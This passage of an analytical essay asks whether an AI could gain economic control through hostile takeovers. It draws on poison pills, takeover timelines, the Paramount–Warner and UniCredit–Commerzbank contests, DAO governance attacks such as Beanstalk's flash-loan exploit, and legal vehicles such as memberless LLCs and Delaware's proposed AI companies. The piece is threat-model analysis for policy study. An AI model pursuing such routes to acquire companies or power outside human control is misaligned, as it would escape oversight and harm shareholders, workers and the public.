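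These laws restrict mergers and large asset deals between the bidder and the target for three years, but they do not stop a majority owner from electing directors. A bidder that needed the target's cash to repay heavy borrowing might have to give up. A bidder that only wanted to decide how the target used its factories could begin as soon as it controlled the board. An AI seeking economic control is closer to the second kind of bidder, so the wait might matter less to an AI than to an ordinary company.

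A board can end a takeover contest by selling the assets the bidder wants. Revlon's board gave Forstmann Little an option to buy two of its divisions for at least $100 million less than its banker thought they were worth. The courts blocked the option because Pantry Pride would have won a much less valuable company. Delaware law also requires a shareholder vote before a company sells substantially all its assets. Smaller sales are easier to defend, and a board may be able to complete one while the bidder waits for an election.

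A lawsuit can delay a bidder for much longer than the case lasts. Airgas sued over the January bylaw immediately after the September meeting and won its final victory 69 days later, which delayed the next election by about eight months. Targets also sue over mistakes in a bidder's documents or harm to competition, although a bidder can often fix its documents and continue.

### Why Britain has no pills

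British rules take most of these defences away from the board. Once the board has reason to believe that a bid may be coming, it needs shareholder approval for any action that might frustrate the bid, such as issuing new shares, granting rights to buy them (as a poison pill does) or selling important assets. Without approval, it can still argue that the price is too low, look for another buyer and raise concerns with regulators.

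The difference reflects a disagreement about who should decide when to sell a company. Wachtell Lipton, which invented the pill and represented Airgas, argues that the pill "level[s] the playing field" between raiders and directors trying to protect shareholders (The Lipton Archive, *Delaware Court Reaffirms the Poison Pill*, 2011). The Airgas board's bargaining helped get Air Products to raise its cash offer by $10 a share. Critics reply that the same power lets bad managers keep their jobs and that shareholders may get nothing from a bid, as happened when Air Products left. The British system gives up some bargaining power so that shareholders have the final choice.

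In the Airgas case, Chandler accepted that most of the company's shareholders would probably have sold at $70. Under the British rules, the board couldn't have stopped them, and the contest would normally have ended within 60 days of the formal offer document. In Delaware, Air Products spent a year trying to buy their shares without success.

Because of the pill, Northgate can't gain control just by buying shares. It also has to win a board election, and even then its own nominees may turn against the bid, as Air Products' did. Even an AI with unlimited money and perfect paperwork would still need the votes of people it didn't control and the consent of directors who had a legal duty to the other shareholders.

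## How long contests last, with two traced date by date

A successful takeover of a listed American company typically ends within five months of the first public bid, but that figure comes almost entirely from friendly deals. Hostile bidders may wait far longer. Air Products spent 16 months pursuing Airgas, and Paramount needed ten months to buy Warner Bros. Discovery. The Italian bank UniCredit disclosed its first large stake in the German bank Commerzbank in September 2024 and still did not control Commerzbank's board in December 2026.

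### The averages

The largest set of figures comes from *Corporate Takeovers* (2008), Betton, Eckbo and Thorburn's survey of bids for American companies between 1980 and 2005. They measured length in trading days (about 252 a year). The table gives their results for contests between listed companies, with calendar days in brackets.

| First bid | Average length if successful | Median length if successful | Contests in which every bidder failed |
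|---|---|---|---|
| Merger proposal | 108 trading days (156) | 96 trading days (139) | 23% |
| Tender offer | 71 trading days (103) | 49 trading days (71) | 28% |

Contests that opened with a tender offer were 53 calendar days shorter on average, within the 35 to 65 days that Offenberg and Pirinsky found for later deals. Much of the difference comes from the shareholder vote that a merger requires. Shareholders must have the voting documents at least 20 business days before the meeting, and Offenberg and Pirinsky put the usual lead-up to a vote at about two months.

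Half of the successful contests that began with a tender offer closed within about ten weeks, but some took long enough to raise the average to nearly fifteen. The median is a better guide to an ordinary case, because the average gives more weight to the contests that went badly for the bidder.

*Takeover Duration and Negotiation Process* (Calcagno, de Bodt and Demidova, 2017) collects several other samples, which give similar or shorter times. All 25,166 successful contests in the 1980–2005 data took an average of about 65 trading days, or three months. This is shorter than either average in the table, probably because the full sample includes private companies, which have few shareholders to persuade. A study of 2,389 cross-border deals between 1981 and 2001 found an average of 96 days.

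### How soon a rival appears

A slow contest is risky for a bidder because it gives rivals time to make a better offer. Calcagno and colleagues estimated this risk from 870 American merger negotiations that buyers started between 1994 and 2014. In their model, the buyer makes an offer each month, and the target either accepts it or waits. Waiting lets both sides learn more about what the merger is worth, but it costs money and may bring in another bidder.

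The model best matched the actual length of negotiations when a rival had about a 10% chance of appearing each month. At that rate, the chance of at least one rival appearing in six months is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%. Calcagno and colleagues give 60% because they add the six monthly chances together. That sum is the average number of rivals, 60 per 100 deals, and it is higher than the share of deals with a rival because some deals would attract more than one.

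Public records show far fewer rivals. The commercial database behind many takeover studies lists an average of 1.01 bidders per deal, compared with about 1.6 in the model. Offenberg and Pirinsky, who collected their data by hand, classified 39.7% of deals from 2007 to 2010 as contested. The 10% estimate of unseen rivals is indirect, since it is based on how long negotiations lasted, but the database clearly misses some of the competition.

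The estimate also covers only private negotiations. Once a bid is public, every possible buyer knows the company may be for sale, and a rival can appear within days. Paramount launched its hostile offer for Warner three days after Warner announced a deal with Netflix.

### What the averages leave out

Northgate opened its tender offer for Harrow Docks on 3 August 2026. If it relied on the average length of tender offers, it would expect to own the company by mid-November, which would probably be much too optimistic.

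Few of the bids behind the average were hostile. Hostile tender offers almost disappeared in the United States after the 1980s, partly because states passed laws against takeovers, according to research that Offenberg and Pirinsky cite. Most tender offers since then have been the last step of a sale the target's board had already agreed to. Northgate, by contrast, still has to overcome Harrow's poison pill and perhaps win an election.

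The average also covers only contests that someone won. Air Products pursued its tender offer for Airgas for a year and then gave up, so a contest like that would count towards the failure rate but not the average length. A failed contest has no completion date, so researchers who want to include it have to choose another end point. Air Products made its last offer on 9 December 2010 and withdrew it 68 days later, so the contest is 68 days longer if it is measured to the withdrawal instead of the last offer.

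These figures also leave out the private phase before the first public bid. Calcagno and colleagues cite an estimate by the economists Audra Boone and Harold Mulherin that this phase lasts about six months on average. In about half of the deals Boone and Mulherin studied, the seller used that time to hold a private auction among several possible buyers. Adding six months to the average for merger proposals gives about 11 months from first contact to completion.

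A bidder that could analyse a company faster might shorten this private phase, but it might also lengthen it. In Calcagno and colleagues' model, the best length for a negotiation first rises and then falls as information becomes more precise. At first, better information lets a cautious buyer raise its offers, which gives the target a reason to wait for the next one. Once the buyer has a good estimate, another month adds too little to justify the delay.

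### Evidence on hostile bids

In Betton and colleagues' toehold data, hostile first bidders won half as often as friendly ones. Figures on how long hostile contests last are much scarcer, but there is some evidence on what prolongs them.

*The Influence of Intervention Decisions on the Duration and Withdrawal* (Ma, 2024) examines 1,434 hostile bids worldwide between 1996 and 2020. Contests lasted longer when the target's shareholders, its directors or a government intervened. They were shorter in countries with stronger legal protection for minority shareholders.

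Hostile bids were also more likely to be withdrawn in countries with strong protection for minority shareholders, so some of these contests may have been short because the bidder gave up. A fixed timetable like Britain's could explain both the shorter contests and the withdrawals, since it forces a bidder to win or leave within a few months.

When shareholders intervened, by contrast, contests lasted longer but the bids were more likely to succeed. Investors who want a higher price may delay a deal without wanting to stop it. The thesis cannot fully separate cause from effect, however, because slow contests also give shareholders and governments more time to intervene.

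A long contest can also damage the company the bidder wants. When the software company Oracle made a tender offer for its competitor PeopleSoft in June 2003, PeopleSoft warned that important employees might leave because they were unsure what would happen to their jobs. Offenberg and Pirinsky use this example to explain why buyers value speed. Customers and suppliers may leave too, so a bidder that waits two years might win a weaker business than it set out to buy.

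### Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery

Warner Bros. Discovery owned a major film studio, the HBO Max streaming service and the news channel CNN. In 2025 it said it was open to selling all or part of its business. Paramount, a competitor that David Ellison's Skydance had bought earlier that year, wanted the whole company. *Paramount rips Warner’s sale ‘process’ as it reveals 2-year-long pursuit* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reports that Paramount made a series of rising bids before it turned hostile. But on 5 December 2025 Warner announced that it would sell its studios and streaming business to Netflix.

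Paramount appealed directly to Warner's shareholders on 8 December, with a tender offer of $30 a share in cash for the entire company. Warner's board objected on 17 December, partly because the Ellison family trust had not given a strong enough guarantee of the money. Paramount (2025) changed its offer on 22 December to address this.

Warner Bros. Discovery (2026) announced on 7 January that its directors had unanimously rejected the new terms as well. They thought the price was too low for the risks involved and that the Netflix deal was more likely to close. The minimum period for a tender offer ended at about this time. Paramount extended its offer repeatedly, but holders of only about 7% of Warner's shares accepted.

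The Justice Department was meanwhile examining the bid. It sent Paramount a second request for documents on 23 December, 15 days after the offer opened. Paramount certified that it had fully answered the request by 9 February, 48 days later, according to a company statement carried by AllYourScreens. The certification started the final ten-day waiting period. Paramount could now tell shareholders that its deal faced fewer regulatory obstacles, but it still needed them to sell their shares or the board to agree.

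Paramount next improved its offer without raising the basic price. Fortune (2026) reported on 10 February that Paramount had promised to pay the $2.8 billion Warner would owe Netflix for ending their agreement. Paramount also added a "ticking fee" of 25 cents a share for every quarter the deal was still unfinished after the end of 2026. The fee would have cost about $650 million a quarter and paid Warner's shareholders a little over 3% a year for waiting.

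As part of a proxy campaign, Paramount also started mailing voting documents to Warner's shareholders around 17 February, asking them to reject the Netflix deal at a special meeting on 20 March (Paramount, 2026). Defeating the deal would have removed Paramount's rival months before shareholders could elect new directors, though it would not have given Paramount control. According to Bloomberg, Paramount had also threatened to sue Warner and was ready to fight for board seats at the next annual meeting.

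Netflix then allowed Warner to reopen talks with Paramount, which raised its offer by a dollar to $31 a share, at an added cost of about $2.6 billion. Paramount (2026) confirmed on 26 February that Warner's board now considered this the better deal. Netflix dropped out, and Paramount and Warner announced a merger agreement the next day. Wachtell Lipton's *Warner Bros. Discovery in its $110 billion acquisition by Paramount* calls it the largest all-cash deal in corporate history.

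The hostile phase lasted 81 days. Paramount needed another 221 days to complete the deal after the bid became friendly, so the target opposed the bid for only about a quarter of the public contest.

Warner's shareholders approved the merger on 23 April. The Justice Department announced in mid-June that it would not intervene, but legal opposition continued. *Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery's $110 Billion Merger Closes* (Manfredi, 2026) describes a fight with 12 state attorneys general and the Writers' Guild of America. Paramount settled with the states on 21 September (Goswami, 2026, *Paramount settles US states' lawsuits, clearing way for Warner Bros. takeover*), agreeing to create a board to protect the editorial independence of its news operations. A federal judge approved the settlement on 30 September (ABC News, 2026, *Judge approves Paramount's settlement with states over Warner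 buyout*), and the merger closed on 6 October.

Paramount also needed approval from the Federal Communications Commission, which limits foreign ownership of American broadcasters. *Paramount completes its takeover of Warner Bros to become one Hollywood giant* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) reports that investors from Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates helped pay for the deal. Paramount expected them to own nearly half of the combined company indirectly, without voting rights. Ellison could therefore use their money and keep control, although critics feared that such large investors would still have influence.

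### UniCredit and Commerzbank

UniCredit has been interested in Commerzbank since 2017. The contest became public in September 2024, when UniCredit disclosed a stake of about 9%. By December it had raised this to about 28%, including derivatives. It needed the bank supervisor's approval to convert all of the derivatives into shares, and received it in March 2025.

For the next year UniCredit did not make an offer for all of Commerzbank. Its stake was already far larger than an ordinary toehold, but going above 30% of the votes would have triggered a mandatory bid. Commerzbank's managers opposed a takeover, and so did the German government, which owned part of the bank. UniCredit was also bidding for the Italian bank Banco BPM until July 2025.

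In March 2026 UniCredit announced a voluntary offer, to be paid in its own shares. The offer opened in May. By July UniCredit's total had reached 47.59%, but it had to wait for regulators' approval before it could take the shares investors had tendered. On 15 October it received approval to take control, but other approvals were still outstanding.

UniCredit also negotiated with the German government, which held 13.3% of Commerzbank. On 19 November Kommersant's *UniCredit договорился с властями Германии о покупке Commerzbank* (2026) reported that the two had reached an agreement. UniCredit promised to keep Commerzbank listed, with its headquarters in Frankfurt, and to include several German citizens on its supervisory board. The government dropped its demand to appoint two members. Commerzbank welcomed these commitments, according to Euronews' *Commerzbank welcomes UniCredit commitments after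 Berlin agreement* (2026).

Once the remaining approvals were in place, UniCredit completed the exchange on 3 December, sooner than it had expected. trend.at's *Unicredit stockt Commerzbank-Anteil weiter auf* (2026) reported on 7 December that its direct stake had risen from 27.9% to 46.3%. Including derivatives, UniCredit had 49.65% of the votes.

Even so, UniCredit did not yet run the bank. A large German company has a management board, which runs the business, and a supervisory board, which appoints the managers. Shareholders elect half of the supervisory board and employees choose the rest. UniCredit's chief executive, Andrea Orcel, wants to replace nearly all the shareholders' representatives at a special meeting on 4 February 2027 and become chairman. Commerzbank's chairman, Jens Weidmann, has refused to have them step aside sooner.

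UniCredit's 46.3% stake would be a majority of the votes cast unless more than 92.6% of shares were voted, so it is in a strong position on any decision that needs a simple majority. The meeting matters because Orcel's plans depend on Commerzbank's managers. He wants to cut about 7,000 jobs and greatly reduce the bank's foreign network, but its chief executive, Bettina Orlopp, has strongly opposed the takeover. Until the boards change, UniCredit lacks economic control of the bank even though it owns almost half of it.

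The length of this contest depends on where one starts counting. The offer took nearly nine months from its announcement to the exchange of shares. From the first disclosed stake to the February meeting, the contest will have taken almost 29 months. Counted from UniCredit's first interest in 2017, it will have lasted about a decade, though UniCredit did not actively pursue Commerzbank for all of that time.

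### Who caused the delays

The next table divides both contests into intervals and gives the main cause of each delay. Many of the entries are judgements because there were often several causes at once. A regulator's review counts as "legal wait" if the bidder could not legally proceed without it, and as "opponent's delay" if officials or courts added time by choosing to investigate further or hear a challenge.

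| Interval | What happened | Length | Main cause | What makes this uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Paramount:** 8 December 2025 to 7 January 2026 | The minimum offer period runs | 30 days | Legal wait | Warner's board was also resisting |
| 7 January to 27 February | Warner's board prefers Netflix | 51 days | Opponent's delay | Paramount could have raised its price sooner |
| 27 February to 23 April | Warner prepares and holds a shareholder vote | 55 days | Legal wait | Part of this went on drafting documents |
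| 23 April to mid-June | The Justice Department continues its review | About 50 days | Opponent's delay | Paramount needed other approvals too |
| Mid-June to 30 September | States challenge the deal, then settle | About 110 days | Opponent's delay | The communications regulator also had to approve the foreign investment |
| 30 September to 6 October | The companies complete the merger | 6 days | Working time | Little |
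| **UniCredit:** September to December 2024 | It builds a position of about 28% | 3 months | Working time | The supply of shares may have set the pace |
| December 2024 to March 2025 | The bank supervisor reviews the stake | 3 months | Legal wait | Little |
| March 2025 to March 2026 | UniCredit holds its stake without bidding | 12 months | Opponent's delay | UniCredit may have chosen to wait |
| March to May 2026 | It prepares the offer document and the regulator checks it | 2 months | Legal wait | Some of this was drafting |
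| May to July 2026 | Shareholders decide whether to accept | 2 months | Legal wait | Little |
| July to 15 October 2026 | UniCredit awaits approval to take control | 3 months | Legal wait | Supervisors had some choice about how long to take |
| 15 October to 3 December 2026 | Remaining approvals arrive | 1.5 months | Legal wait | UniCredit was also negotiating with the government |
| 3 December 2026 to 4 February 2027 | UniCredit waits for a shareholder meeting | 2 months | Opponent's delay | Calling a meeting takes time anyway |

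These are the totals:

| | Legal wait | Opponent's delay | Working time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paramount, 302 days | 85 days | About 211 days | 6 days |
| UniCredit, about 28.5 months | 11.5 months | 14 months | 3 months |

Working time was the main cause of only 2% of the delay in Paramount's public contest and 11% in UniCredit's. Paramount's figure would rise only to 19% even if the whole 51-day standoff in January and February counted as Paramount's own work on a better offer.

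UniCredit's result is much weaker because it depends on how we count the year in which it made no offer. If UniCredit spent that year preparing its bid, its working time rises to 15 months, more than half of the total. If it was waiting for a better moment, the year doesn't fit any of the three categories. UniCredit probably chose at least some of the delay, since it was also pursuing Banco BPM.

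The 48 days Paramount spent answering the Justice Department are not counted as working time because they overlapped with other delays. Even if Paramount had produced every document overnight, Warner's board could still have preferred Netflix until late February. Faster work would have helped only if finishing the federal review early had changed the minds of the board or shareholders.

A bidder has more influence over delays caused by opponents than over legal waits, because it can offer opponents something. If Paramount had offered $31 a share in December, Warner might have agreed weeks earlier. Paramount had good reason to start lower, since it could not know in advance how small an increase would be enough. UniCredit had to make promises to the German government, and Paramount had to make concessions to the states. A more persuasive bidder, or one willing to pay more, might have shortened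 these delays considerably, but the legal waits would have stayed largely the same.

Both contests involved very large companies in heavily regulated industries, so approvals probably took a larger share of the time than they would in a bid for a company like Harrow. The table also leaves out the time before each contest became public. Paramount already had its documents and most of its finance ready on 8 December 2025, and UniCredit had been interested in Commerzbank for seven years. The bidders therefore did much of their work before the first date in the table, and a faster bidder could have saved the most time in that period.

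## Takeovers of organisations governed by software

The speed of the public fights for Warner and Commerzbank depended mostly on rules and opponents. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, has far fewer such rules. Its members vote with tradable digital tokens, and a program on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) applies its rules and often carries out its decisions. DAOs are therefore a test of how fast control can change hands when no law requires anyone to wait. After several attacks, many DAOs added their own waiting periods.

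### Voting with tokens

Most large DAOs run financial services, such as lending or currency exchange, and keep a treasury of digital assets. *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024), puts their combined treasuries at more than $30 billion. A new DAO usually gives some tokens to early users and reserves others for its developers and investors. Anyone can then buy them. Each token normally carries one vote, like an ordinary share, but buyers can stay anonymous and split their holdings among many accounts. DAOs generally have no disclosure threshold or mandatory bid.

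A holder with enough tokens can file a proposal containing instructions for the program, such as a payment from the treasury. The others then vote, typically over several days. If a majority votes in favour and turnout is high enough, the program can make the payment without approval from a board or a court.

This describes only about half of the large DAOs. *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examined 48 and found that 24 voted on the blockchain itself. The other 24 voted elsewhere, and most of them relied on a few trusted keyholders to carry out the result. Those keyholders can refuse, which gives them some of the power of a company's board.

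Buying a majority of the votes cast can take few tokens because turnout is often low. Across the 26 DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues measured, an average of only 5% of all tokens were used in recent votes. Many holders pass their votes to a delegate, and Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues (2026) found in *Systematizing DAO Governance* that the largest delegate held a median of 42% of the delegated votes. A few large delegates can defeat a hostile proposal if they notice it in time.

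### Beanstalk's one-day delay

Beanstalk issued a stablecoin, a digital currency designed to hold a steady value. On 17 April 2022 an attacker gained control of Beanstalk's voting system with a flash loan, which the borrower takes out and repays within a single blockchain transaction. Flash loans require no collateral, so the attacker could borrow about $1 billion without being rich.

The loan gave the attacker 79% of the votes in Beanstalk, according to *Explained*, an account of the attack by the security firm Halborn. An emergency proposal needed only two-thirds to pass. Within moments, the attacker approved a proposal, took the treasury's assets and repaid the loan. Beanstalk lost about $182 million, and the attacker made about $76 million. Morris (2022) reported in *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto* that the project offered a reward for the return of 90% of the money.

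Beanstalk had a built-in delay of seven days for ordinary proposals and one day for emergency proposals, according to LancerShield's *Beanstalk Flash Loan Governance Exploit*. The attacker met the one-day requirement by filing the proposal a day before the attack.

The 24-hour delay failed because it came before the attacker needed the votes. The program counted the votes held when the proposal took effect, so during the delay holders saw a proposal that had no large buyer behind it and was described as a donation to Ukraine. Once the attacker had the votes, there was no second delay to give holders time to object.

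Northgate could not do this to Harrow Docks. Even if it borrowed 79% of Harrow's shares on the day of the annual meeting, it would have no votes, because the record date would have passed weeks earlier.

The auditor of Beanstalk's code blamed a flaw in a version it had not reviewed. Blockworks' *Algo Stablecoin Protocol Beanstalk Cut Down by Governance Hijack* reports that Beanstalk's developers disputed this account.

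### Four months at Compound

Compound, a large lending DAO, faced a slower contest in 2024. A trader known as Humpy led a group called the Golden Boys, which wanted Compound to put some of its own COMP tokens into an investment product the group had designed. The group presented this as a way for holders to earn income, but many holders saw it as an attack on the treasury. Unchained's *Compound governance attackers agree to cancel proposal in exchange for staking product* notes estimates that the plan would have given Humpy enough COMP to influence later votes.

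Pahari and colleagues reconstructed the contest from public records:

| Date in 2024 | What happened | Votes for | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 March | Humpy's account receives its first large transfer of COMP | | |
| 6 May | Humpy proposes moving 92,000 COMP | 95,865 | 710,978 |
| 15 July | Humpy makes a second proposal for 92,000 COMP | 118,530 | 578,664 |
| 24 July | A third proposal asks for 499,000 COMP | 682,191 | 633,636 |
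| 10 August | Compound's holders propose an emergency veto | 1,398,783 | 0 |

The third proposal, worth about $24 million, passed on 28 July after three days of voting. About 82% of the votes in favour arrived in the last 34 minutes. Opponents had easily won the first two votes and may have seen no need to vote again, especially as voting on a blockchain costs money.

Members of Compound's forum suspected that Humpy's group held about 325,000 COMP, but the group had gathered more than 680,000 across 29 accounts, including 118,089 that Humpy had borrowed. In an American company, the group would have had to disclose its combined stake after passing 5%, but Compound's holders had no such warning.

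Compound's program delayed approved proposals by two days. This gave the losing side time to respond, but nobody could cancel the payment. Some holders instead proposed handing control of the program to a small group of trusted keyholders. The two sides then reached a deal. Both withdrew their proposals, so Humpy's group did not get the $24 million, and Compound promised to pay a share of its profits to holders who locked up their tokens.

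A Compound proposal needed only about a week to clear the built-in delays, yet the group took four months to win a vote. Even without securities regulators or a board to contend with, it spent much of that time acquiring tokens, and other holders defeated it twice. Beanstalk's attacker avoided nearly all of this by borrowing the votes and using them before anyone could respond.

### Remedies and their counterparts in company law

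The rules that DAOs have adopted or considered often resemble company law, though nobody designed them to copy it. Like the Williams Act, they mostly give the people affected more time to learn what is happening and respond.

| Rule in the software | Problem it addresses | Nearest counterpart for companies |
|---|---|---|
| Only tokens held on an earlier date can vote | Someone buys or borrows votes at the last moment | Record date |
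| Voting starts some days after the proposal | Holders hear of it too late | Advance notice of nominations and meetings |
| Voting lasts longer if decisive votes come late | A surprise at the deadline | Ten more business days after a price change in a tender offer |
| An approved proposal waits before taking effect | Nobody can stop a harmful decision in time | Merger-control waiting period |
| A small group can veto a proposal | A hostile buyer wins the vote | Poison pill |
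| Holders can leave with their share of the treasury | A minority cannot escape a new majority | Mandatory bid |

Basing voting power on the tokens each holder had at an earlier date is the most direct defence against an attack like the one on Beanstalk. It also helped in a contest at Indexed Finance, a DAO that people had largely lost interest in after a hack in 2021. In November 2023 an attacker spent ten hours buying tokens and proposed taking what was left of the DAO's treasury. Holders narrowly voted the proposal down.

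Fearing a second attempt, the token holders proposed locking the treasury permanently so that no one could use it. A different attacker then bought enough tokens to win a vote on a rival proposal, but too late to vote on the holders' proposal. Because the holders' proposal would take effect first, the attacker could win the vote and still get nothing. After negotiating through messages attached to blockchain transactions, the attacker accepted about $10,000 to withdraw. When a company buys off a hostile shareholder in this way, the payment is called greenmail.

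When a vote counts tokens held on an earlier date, someone can buy tokens, sell them after that date and still vote, without caring what happens to their price. Companies have the same weakness. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites early evidence that some voters held tokens only for the life of a single proposal, and warns that a trader could bet against a token and then vote to harm the organisation. Empery Digital's board raised a similar worry about ATG's bet against Bitcoin. Some DAOs require holders to lock up their tokens before voting, which makes a quick sale harder. However, *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026) found that this requirement helps concentrate votes among fewer holders.

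Three DAOs in Pahari and colleagues' study extend voting by two days if a proposal reaches the minimum turnout late. Lido, another large DAO, accepts only votes against a proposal on the last day of voting. Either rule would probably have changed the outcome at Compound, because opponents would have had time to respond to the late votes.

A delay after the vote is useful only if someone can act during it. Madhwal and colleagues stress that holders must spot the problem and that somebody must have the authority to cancel the proposal. The waiting period in merger control would likewise achieve little if officials could not extend it or go to court. Even if nobody can cancel the proposal, the delay gives users time to withdraw their own money before the change takes effect.

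Vetoes raise the same dispute as poison pills. In 2021 most of the registered votes at Venus, a lending project, supported a proposal to take control of its treasury, but the veto holder cancelled it. This may have saved the treasury, but it overruled the majority. In Delaware, directors who keep a pill have to justify it to a court, whereas a DAO's keyholders may answer to nobody unless its rules provide for their removal.

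A minority that can leave with its share of the assets has less need for a veto. At NounsDAO, many holders moved to a new organisation and took their share of the treasury with them. This works for money that the program can divide, but holders of 30% of Harrow's shares would struggle to take their share of a physical asset such as a dock.

### How well the remedies work

In the best count of attacks, Feichtinger and colleagues found only 28 incidents by searching public reports and asking experts. Pahari and colleagues later judged that better voting rules would have prevented 16 of them. Six of the 16 involved bugs in the voting program, and in the other ten someone acquired enough tokens to influence the vote.

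Five of those ten attempts failed. Pahari and colleagues note that in all five, trusted people could veto the proposal or refuse to carry it out. This supports using vetoes, but ten cases are too few to estimate how much protection they give. Attackers may also avoid organisations with a veto, in which case the figures would understate its value. The original list predates the Compound vote and probably misses small attempts that nobody reported.

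Several successful attacks met almost no resistance. At Build Finance in February 2022, holders defeated a takeover proposal after a warning in their chat channel. The attacker tried again the next day without anyone noticing, gained control and made about $470,000. At Yuan Finance, someone had a veto but never used it. In October 2023 an attacker took the assets of Synthetify, an inactive DAO, after a seven-day vote in which nobody else took part. A longer wait would probably not have saved it, though software that read every proposal and alerted holders might have.

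Trusted groups can act quickly once they know about a problem. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examined 52 emergency interventions on blockchains, most of them responses to thefts and technical faults rather than hostile votes. Small groups of keyholders took a median of about 30 minutes to contain the problem, appointed councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and general votes took days or weeks. These times start at the first credible alert, so they exclude any period in which nobody noticed the problem. Beanstalk's 24 hours would have been ample for a group of keyholders or a council that recognised the threat and had the power to stop it.

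Many DAOs still lacked these protections when Pahari and colleagues examined them. Nine of the 24 that voted on the blockchain had no delay after a vote, and the rest waited one to three days. Fifteen of the 48 had nobody who could stop a harmful proposal. A longer wait or a veto can also hold up urgent repairs and ordinary business.

### Taking a treasury and running a business

Without legally required waiting periods, control of an organisation's votes can change hands in seconds. But the attackers at Beanstalk and Build Finance took digital assets, which a program can transfer in one step. Beanstalk's attacker held a majority only while the loan lasted, which was long enough to empty the treasury but not to run the organisation.

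Suppose Harrow adopted token voting and let a program control its bank account. If the program had Beanstalk's flaw, Northgate could borrow a majority of the votes and take the money almost immediately. Northgate would still need crane operators to come to work, shipping companies to keep using the port and suppliers to deliver fuel. Any of them could leave if they distrusted the new owner. To gain economic control of the docks, Northgate would have to keep its votes and these people's cooperation for years.

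Even digital assets can depend on other people's cooperation. In May 2025 thieves stole about $220 million from Cetus, a currency exchange on the Sui blockchain. Elem and Talmon describe how the people running the network refused to process transactions from two of the thieves' accounts, which froze $162 million. Holders of 90.9% of the network's voting power then approved a change to the software to recover the frozen money.

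## What an AI would need to make these moves

A program can empty a badly designed treasury in seconds, but buying an ordinary company involves banks, courts, regulators and shareholders. An AI in Northgate's position would need a legal identity to hold the shares, money to pay for them and the agreement of many people. It would need most of these again for every further company, and working faster would help it get only some of them.

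### Who would own the shares

Nearly every step of a bid requires a legal person, meaning a human or an organisation that can own property, sign contracts and appear in court. Someone has to hold Harrow's shares, borrow the money and sign the SEC filings. American law does not treat an AI system as a legal person, so an AI can't do these things in its own name.

A company can do these things, though, and its owners can let an AI run the business. *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (Quinn, 2026) describes Andon Market, a San Francisco shop where an AI agent called Luna chooses the stock, sets prices and hires employees. Delaware's rule that directors must be human would keep Luna off a corporation's board, but it would not stop human directors from following all of Luna's advice.

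The law professor Shawn Bayern has argued since 2014 that an AI could do without the human directors too. His argument uses the limited liability company (LLC), whose owners, called members, set most of its rules in an operating agreement. A founder could write an agreement that binds the LLC to a program's decisions, and then give up membership. The LLC could still own property and sign contracts, but nobody inside it could overrule the program.

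In 2018 another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, responded with alarm in *Algorithmic Entities*. *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern 2019) quotes LoPucki's warning that "the survival of the human race may depend" on rejecting the argument's premises. Matthew Scherer, who writes on AI and law, doubted that the method would work, because courts would not let an LLC continue after its only member had left.

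Bayern replied that even if an LLC must have members, two LLCs could be members of each other. In a post on the University of Oxford's law blog, Bayern (2019) asked how a company with no members differs from one with thousands of members who can act only unanimously. Courts already tolerate companies whose owners are deadlocked, so they would struggle to distinguish the two. One permissive state might be enough, since American states generally leave a company's internal affairs to the law of the state where it was formed.

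Bayern's reading of the statutes is hard to dismiss, but it helps a would-be bidder less than it seems to. Bayern accepts that legislators could repeal the statutes and that a state could ask a court to dissolve such a company. The company would also have to report a large stake and face poison pills, like any other buyer.

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a type of company that AIs would run but identifiable humans would have to own. The proposal responds to the difficulty of telling AI agents apart, since a single task may involve many short-lived copies of several models. The company, called an "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, could own property, make contracts and go to court. A change of owner would take effect only once it was on the public record. An AI manager would hold a secure digital key and could give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority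 to spend up to $100. The law would recognise only actions that carried valid credentials.

The public record could help regulators decide whether several buyers are really one. If three A-corps each bought 2% of Harrow, it would show whether they had the same owner. The decision would be harder if the A-corps had different owners but their managers were copies of one model and reached the same decisions without communicating.

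Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to obey the law to avoid losing their assets in lawsuits, since AIs need money and computing power for almost any goal. But an A-corp could also use those assets to buy a toehold in a takeover target.

Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points to a weakness in relying on liability. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner could split its activity among many of them. Requiring each to hold a minimum amount of capital would therefore achieve little. And if many entities run on the same model, one defect could cause harm through all of them at once.

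### The law in 2026

The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, is the most detailed official proposal. It would allow an AI agent to manage a new kind of business called an Artificial Intelligence Company, or AIC. Each AIC would have exactly one owner, a human or a Delaware company, who would have to keep it adequately funded. One AIC could not own another, so AICs could not use the memberless or mutually owned structures that Bayern describes.

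AICs would exist only within a supervised 30-month trial. A committee with ten voting members, including the attorney general and the chief justice, would normally decide on each application within 30 days, and could give itself up to 30 more. The owner would have to be able to shut down the AI agent. The Secretary of State could suspend the test immediately and order the AIC to dissolve if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of the rules.

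An AIC would be a poor vehicle for a hostile bid. It could do business only within the purpose the committee had approved, and each test would have to end within 24 months, which is shorter than UniCredit's contest for Commerzbank. The draft also limits tests to "counterparties", which it defines as entities, not individuals. A tender offer must be open to every shareholder, including individuals, so an AIC apparently could not make one.

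In *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026) argue for the bill. They think a ban would fail and that AI-run businesses would move abroad or onto anonymous networks, beyond the reach of any court. An AIC, they argue, would at least give injured people someone to sue. Both have a stake in the plan. John Nay runs Norm Ai, the company leading the project with the state, and Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is the Secretary of State who would chair the committee.

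*The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues instead that granting legal personhood to today's most advanced AI systems would be disastrous, and recommends that natural persons keep control.

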